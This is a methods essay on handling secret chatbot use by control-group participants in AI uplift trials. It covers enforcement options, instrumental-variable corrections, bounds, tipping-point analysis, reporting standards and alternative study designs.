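Supervision can also make it harder to recruit the right people. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Asking lawyers to travel to a supervised room would make them even harder to recruit. A strict ban can also drive away people who depend on AI in their daily work, as METR found with software developers.

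Xu and Malkin suggest a compromise in which crowdsourcing platforms offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for online exams. These browsers block other programs and websites during the task, so they would stop most chatbot use on the participant's own computer. Researchers could keep large online samples without building the technology themselves. Participants could still use a chatbot on their phones unless someone watched them.

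Researchers who can't afford to supervise everyone could randomly assign part of the control arm to a supervised room and let the rest work at home. If both groups did equally well, it would be less likely that secret chatbot use had helped the home group much. If the home group did much better, secret chatbot use would be one possible reason, though people might also work better in familiar surroundings. To separate these explanations, the researchers could repeat the comparison on a task that chatbots don't help with much.

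## Can analysis and reporting repair a contaminated comparison?

Researchers can often estimate the effect of AI from a contaminated trial if they know how common AI use was in each arm. They divide the difference in outcomes between the arms by the difference in the rate of AI use. Under fairly demanding assumptions, the result is the average effect on people who use AI only when assigned to it. Dropping control participants who cheated is less reliable and can make the estimate too low or too high. If nobody knows how many people cheated, researchers can only estimate a range of possible effects or calculate how much secret use it would take to change the conclusion.

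### Dropping the people who cheated

A per-protocol analysis keeps only participants who followed the rules. In the earlier example, 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, but 30% of the control arm secretly uses a chatbot, so the trial measures an effect of 14 percentage points instead of 20. Suppose all the secret users confess in an amnesty and the researchers remove them from the analysis. If the secret users were typical participants, 10% of the remaining control group succeeds, and the difference is the correct 20 points.

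People who cheat may not be typical, though. They may be weaker participants who got stuck. Suppose only 3% of them would have succeeded without AI, compared with 13% of everyone else, so that the overall average is still 10%. After they are excluded, 13% of the control group succeeds and the measured effect is 17 points. If the secret users were instead stronger participants, with an unaided success rate of 17% against 7% for the rest, the measured effect would be 23 points.

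The error arises because the researchers remove people from only one arm. Random assignment put the same kinds of people in both arms, so about 30% of the treatment arm would also have cheated if they had been in the control arm. Nobody can identify them, because they were allowed to use AI.

An as-treated analysis compares everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't, so it moves the secret users into the AI group instead of dropping them. It has a similar weakness. With arms of equal size, it would give an estimate of 15.4 points if the secret users were weaker and 24.6 if they were stronger. Sussman and Hayward (2010), in *An IV for the RCT*, call both methods "flawed and inaccurate".

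Researchers could reweight the remaining control participants so that they match the original group in age, schooling and scores on a test taken before the study. This works only if those characteristics account for the difference between people who cheat and people who don't. The test might measure ability, but probably not how badly someone wanted to do well. *Randomised controlled trials and clinical maternity care* points out that such adjustments rely on untestable assumptions similar to those in observational studies.

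Reporting both an intention-to-treat and a per-protocol analysis doesn't solve the problem either. Dodd (2022) notes that researchers often do this in non-inferiority trials, although both estimates are generally biased when the people who depart from their assignment differ from the rest. In the example with weaker secret users, the two analyses estimate the uplift at 14 and 17 points. A company that considers an uplift of 20 points unacceptable could find this agreement reassuring, even though both figures are too low.

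### Dividing by the difference in use

A better method starts from what each person would do in either arm. Some people would use AI in both arms, and some would use it in neither. The rest would use it only if assigned to the treatment arm, and statisticians call them compliers. People who would behave the same way in both arms get the same results in both, on average, so they add nothing to the measured difference. All of it comes from the compliers:

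measured difference = share of compliers × average effect on compliers

AI users in the treatment arm are the compliers plus the people who would use AI anyway. In the control arm, they are only the people who would use it anyway. The share of compliers is therefore the difference in use between the arms, and dividing by it gives the complier average causal effect:

complier average causal effect = measured difference / (share using AI in treatment arm − share using AI in control arm)

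In the example, this is 14 / (1 − 0.3) = 20 points. The researchers need to know how many control participants used a chatbot, but not which ones. It also doesn't matter whether the secret users were weak or strong. The table shows what each analysis would give if AI raised everyone's chance of success by 20 points.

| Analysis | Secret users are typical | Secret users are weaker | Secret users are stronger |
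|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| As-treated | 20 | 15.4 | 24.6 |
| Per-protocol | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Complier average causal effect | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Economists and statisticians know this as an instrumental variables method. The instrument is the random assignment, which changes how many people use AI but is unrelated to their ability or motivation. In *Instrumental variable methods for causal inference*, a tutorial for health researchers, Baiocchi, Cheng and Small (2014) describe the method as a way to control for unmeasured differences between groups. In *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials*, Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that it should be central to trials in which people may not follow their assignment. They say it can address both the dilution of intention-to-treat estimates and the selection bias of per-protocol ones.

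In Contractor and Reyes's classroom trial, 68% of the students allowed to use ChatGPT did so, compared with 1% of the control group. Dividing the 6.7-point difference on the first test by the difference in use (0.67) gives 10 points, the effect they report for students who used ChatGPT because they were allowed to. Nearly all of this correction accounts for students who were offered the AI but didn't use it. If secret use in the control group had been as high as the 18% suggested by the AI detector, the estimate would have been 13.4 points.

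In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of menopausal hormone therapy, many women in the control group started the treatment anyway, and many in the treatment group did not adhere to it. Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Instrumental Variables Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*. Their estimates of both risks and benefits were substantially larger than the intention-to-treat estimates behind the treatment guidelines.

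The method can also make trials comparable when their compliance rates differ. *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention to screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials* (Angrist and Hull, 2023) applied it to five trials in which many people skipped the screening they were offered. The corrected estimates showed a stable reduction in colorectal cancer. In the earlier example of two identical uplift trials with 10% and 50% secret use, the corrected result would be 20 points in both.

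### What the correction depends on

The correction is valid only if the assigned arm affects people's results solely through their use of AI. *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable*, a methods paper for genetic studies that takes the randomised trial as its model case, mentions broken blinding and placebo effects as ways this condition can fail. Participants in an uplift study always know whether they have AI, so the risk is considerable. If the ban discouraged control participants and lowered their success rate by 2 points, the measured difference would be 16 points and the corrected one 22.9. Dividing by 0.7 enlarges any such error along with the effect.

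Contractor and Reyes's trial may have had this problem. More of the AI-allowed group broke the rules during the first test, which could account for about 2.2 points of the 6.7-point difference between the groups. If being in that group caused the extra cheating separately from learning with ChatGPT, dividing the remaining 4.5 points by 0.67 would put the gain from learning with ChatGPT at about 6.7 points instead of 10.

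The analysis assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, which *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* calls the no-defiers assumption. A defier in an uplift study might ignore an unfamiliar tool if assigned to the treatment arm, but use a favourite chatbot if assigned to the control arm, where it is forbidden. Defiers are probably rare in short studies but could be more common if the supplied tool is awkward to use.

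The correction also requires the secretly used chatbot to be about as good as the supplied one. In the earlier example of secret users with a better model, dividing the measured 5 points by 0.7 gives about 7, still far below 20. Spillover would cause errors too, because people who got AI help from others would count as non-users.

Even when all these conditions hold, the result is the effect on compliers, which can be far below the average effect for everyone if the secret users are the people who gain most. The paper on time-dependent non-compliance describes the TARGET trial, in which patients with worse hearing seemed to benefit more from surgery and were also more likely to have surgery that the trial had not assigned to them. If the same is true of chatbots, a misuse study could correct for secret use and still underestimate what the most capable users can do.

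The correction doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Dividing both ends of the confidence interval by 0.7 widens it, and an interval that included zero still includes it. The real uncertainty is even greater, because this calculation treats the 30% rate of secret use as exactly known. The intention-to-treat analysis is usually enough to test whether AI had any effect.

Ratios need a different calculation. The measured risk ratio in the example is 30 / 16, or about 1.9. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 2.7, but the true ratio is 3. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* (2017) uses data from a surgical trial. It concludes that methods for correcting risk ratios exist and may be better than the standard estimates, but need testing in more kinds of trial.

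### When the rate of use is wrong

All of these calculations need an estimate of secret use, which in most trials is the least reliable number. Suppose only a third of the secret users confess, so the researchers believe 10% of the control arm used a chatbot. The corrected effect is then 14 / 0.9, or 15.6 points. Removing the people who confessed would also give 15.6 points if secret users were typical participants, because the other two thirds of secret users would still be in the control group.

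The correction can also overestimate the effect. If a detector's false alarms led the researchers to believe that 45% had cheated, they would calculate 14 / 0.55, or 25.5 points. Counting light use as full use also inflates the estimate. In the earlier example of people who used a chatbot only after hours and got half the benefit, dividing the measured 17 points by 0.7 would give 24.3, while dividing by the correct 0.85 gives 20.

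This is a practical problem in long studies, where one control participant may ask a chatbot a single question and another may use one every night. Angrist, Ferman and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure*, address a similar problem in ISCHEMIA, a heart disease trial in which many control patients crossed over to the invasive treatment. Their method accounts for exposure that varies over time. An uplift study could use a similar method only if the researchers knew when and how much control participants used chatbots, and a yes-or-no question in an exit survey wouldn't provide that information.

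### Bounds and tipping points

When the assumptions are doubtful, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest effects that fit the data. Suppose they know which control participants secretly used AI, but not how those participants would have done without it. The 70% who followed the rules have a success rate of 10%, which contributes 7 percentage points to the control arm's overall rate. Without AI, anywhere from none to all of the other 30% might have succeeded, contributing 0 to 30 points. The control arm's success rate without AI would therefore be between 7% and 37%. If the AI arm's success rate is 30%, the average effect of AI across all participants is between −7 and 23 points.

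This range is too wide to be much use, but the modest assumption that AI did not lower the secret users' success rate narrows it considerably. Since 30% of them succeeded with AI, at most 30% would have succeeded without it. The whole arm's success rate without AI is then at most 16%, and the effect lies between 14 and 23 points. The lower limit is the intention-to-treat estimate. With 9% secret use, as in surveys on Prolific, the same reasoning gives a range of about 18 to 21 points, which is precise enough for most decisions. Sampling error would widen all of these ranges.

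Researchers who don't know which participants cheated can still calculate the corrected effect for several plausible rates of secret use. For example, if an exit survey suggested 10% and a detector suggested 40%, the corrected effect would be between 15.6 and 23.3 points. This range depends on the accuracy of the two rates and on the same assumptions as the complier average causal effect.

In a tipping-point analysis, researchers calculate how much secret use would overturn their conclusion. Suppose again that a company will release a model only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its uplift is below 20 points. With 500 people per arm and 30% secret use, the expected interval runs from about 9 to 19.1 points, so the model passes. But if just 5% of the control arm had secretly used a chatbot and got the full benefit, the corrected upper end would be 19.1 divided by 0.95, or about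 20.1 points, and the model should have failed. In the tightly controlled laboratory trial, about 5% of the control arm admitted using AI, so the company should not rely on this result without very good evidence of compliance.

A trial of the same size would be much more convincing if 10% of the control arm and 15% of the treatment arm succeeded. Its interval would run from about 1 to 9 points, and roughly 55% of the control arm would have had to cheat for the corrected upper end to reach 20 points. Researchers can calculate this percentage without detecting any secret users, and readers can then judge whether that much cheating is plausible. If secret users got only half the usual benefit, twice as many would have to cheat, so even cheating by the whole control arm would not overturn this trial's conclusion.

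Positive results in productivity trials seldom need this kind of check. If secret users do no worse with AI than without it, more secret use can only raise the corrected estimate.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can make these calculations only if researchers publish the rate of use in each arm, and medical researchers often haven't measured it. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers 234 articles, only 23 (10%) of which counted how many control participants had received the treatment. In those articles, the middle half of the rates ranged from 5% to 33%, so a reader can't safely assume a typical value for a trial that reports none.

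STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists 28 criteria for reporting the results of dangerous-capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The criteria don't cover uplift studies, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on them, based on interviews with people who had run them. It recommends that researchers report how they tried to prevent rule-breaking and contamination, describe notable cases, and discuss how these may have affected the results.

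Several of the 28 criteria do concern people, either human graders or the experts whose scores many benchmarks compare with a model's. For full credit on how the experts were tested, a report must mention any sign that they did not follow instructions. Secret chatbot use would raise the experts' score and make the model look less capable by comparison. However, the example of a good answer that McCaslin and colleagues provide describes experts who worked remotely for up to eight hours, with bonuses for high scores and a ban on AI tools. It includes how hard the experts said they had tried, but not how the ban was enforced or whether anyone broke it. A company could follow this example closely and still leave readers unable to judge the expert baseline.

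*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further, with 33 guidelines written for uplift trials. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Together, the two documents suggest that a report on a trial with a no-AI group should cover at least five things.

A paper should give the exact wording of the no-AI rule that participants read. "No AI" could mean no ChatGPT during the session, or no chatbot on any device until the study ends, and the ban may or may not cover AI summaries in search results. Under the guidelines, researchers should justify the control condition and define violations with examples before the study starts.

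A description of enforcement should distinguish what the researchers blocked, what they monitored and what they trusted participants not to do. "We monitored participants" could refer to screen recordings or to logs of the study's own chatbot, but those logs can't show whether participants used other chatbots.

The report should then state how many people used AI in each arm, how much they used it, and how the researchers found out. The guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. A threshold like that makes sense for the treatment arm, but a control participant could change their result by using AI on one hard question, so any use in the control arm should count as noncompliance. The report should also give the number of people who didn't answer if the researchers used an exit survey, and the error rates if they used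 a detector.

Researchers need to report how many exclusions they made in each arm and why, along with the results before and after those exclusions. The guidelines recommend that researchers decide before the study which violations will lead to exclusion, and that the people who review suspected violations work blind.

Finally, researchers should register their analyses before they see the data. In the running example, different analyses of the same trial could give anything from 14 to about 25 points, and a researcher who had seen all the results might choose the most convenient one. *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention*, the protocol for a study of maternal health care in Madagascar, specifies in advance a main analysis by intention to treat. It also commits the researchers to a secondary "contamination-adjusted" analysis, because some women in the control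 areas may use the scheme and some in the intervention areas may not.

The guidelines recommend the same order for AI trials, with the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier average causal effect as a check on it. This is sensible for a company deciding whether to give its staff a writing assistant. In a misuse study, however, the intention-to-treat effect tends to understate the risk, so researchers should report the corrected estimate and the tipping point just as prominently.

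Most of this fits in a short passage, which for the running example might read: "Control participants were allowed to search the web but not to use chatbots on any device during the two-day study. We blocked chatbot sites on study laptops but did not monitor phones. In an anonymous exit survey, 10% of the control arm reported using a chatbot, and we think rates up to 30% are plausible. The difference between the arms was 14 points, or 16 to 20 points after correcting for chatbot use at those rates."

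Some misuse studies leave out details that could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the share of control participants who opened ChatGPT, so researchers will rarely have a security reason to withhold that figure.

The experts in Paskov and colleagues' study regarded after-the-fact analysis as a valuable complement to good design, but not a substitute for it. They noted that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs, which researchers can use to audit what participants did. In the control arm, however, those logs often don't capture secret chatbot use.

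### Designs that do not need an AI-free group

Researchers can study some questions about AI without asking anyone to give it up. In a randomised encouragement design, everyone may use AI, and the researchers encourage a random half to do so, perhaps with a free subscription or a reminder. Suppose that 50% of people would use AI without encouragement and 80% would with it. If using AI raises the chance of success by 20 points, from 10% to 30%, then 20% of the unencouraged group and 26% of the encouraged group will succeed. Dividing the 6-point difference in success by the 30-point difference in use (0.3) gives the 20-point effect of using AI.

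Participants are not banned from using AI, so they have less reason to hide their use and researchers can get better records of it. But the design needs a much larger sample. Detecting a difference of 6 points with 80% power would take about 770 people per arm, compared with 59 in an uncontaminated trial with an AI-free group. The encouragement must also affect results only through AI use. A training session could violate this condition if it taught people something about the task itself, a risk that McCaslin and colleagues raise about AI training in uplift studies.

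If nearly everyone already uses AI, encouragement changes little and the design fails, as it did in the first year of the *Sesame Street* evaluation. Even when the design works, it measures AI's effect only on people who would use it only if someone encouraged them. That estimate is useful to an employer deciding whether to promote a tool to reluctant staff, but of little use for judging how much AI helps a determined attacker, who needs no encouragement.

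Researchers can also compare two levels of access. One group might use any public chatbot, while the other also gets an unreleased model, which the control group can't secretly obtain. If 30% of people succeed with existing chatbots and 38% with the new model, the added effect is 8 percentage points, and the study needs about 550 people per arm to detect it. A company that wants to know what its release would add to the tools already available should probably prefer this design. Researchers could also measure how much protection a model's safeguards provide by giving one group the model with them and the other the same model without them.

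Companies could get a similar comparison from ordinary product launches. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts pointed out that companies often release a product in stages because they can't give it to everybody at once. If the order depends on server capacity or region rather than on who the users are, researchers can compare people who already have the product with people who are still waiting. This shows the effect on real customers doing their own work. It is less useful for studying misuse, since the researchers don't set the tasks and few customers are likely to attempt anything dangerous.

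None of these comparisons between newer and older AI measures AI's total contribution, so the "boiling frog" problem remains. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect in benchmarks. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving every study's control group the same old model, preferably one the researchers can run themselves so that no company can update or withdraw it. But control participants given an outdated model may be tempted to secretly use a newer one, and the researchers would again have to find out how many did.
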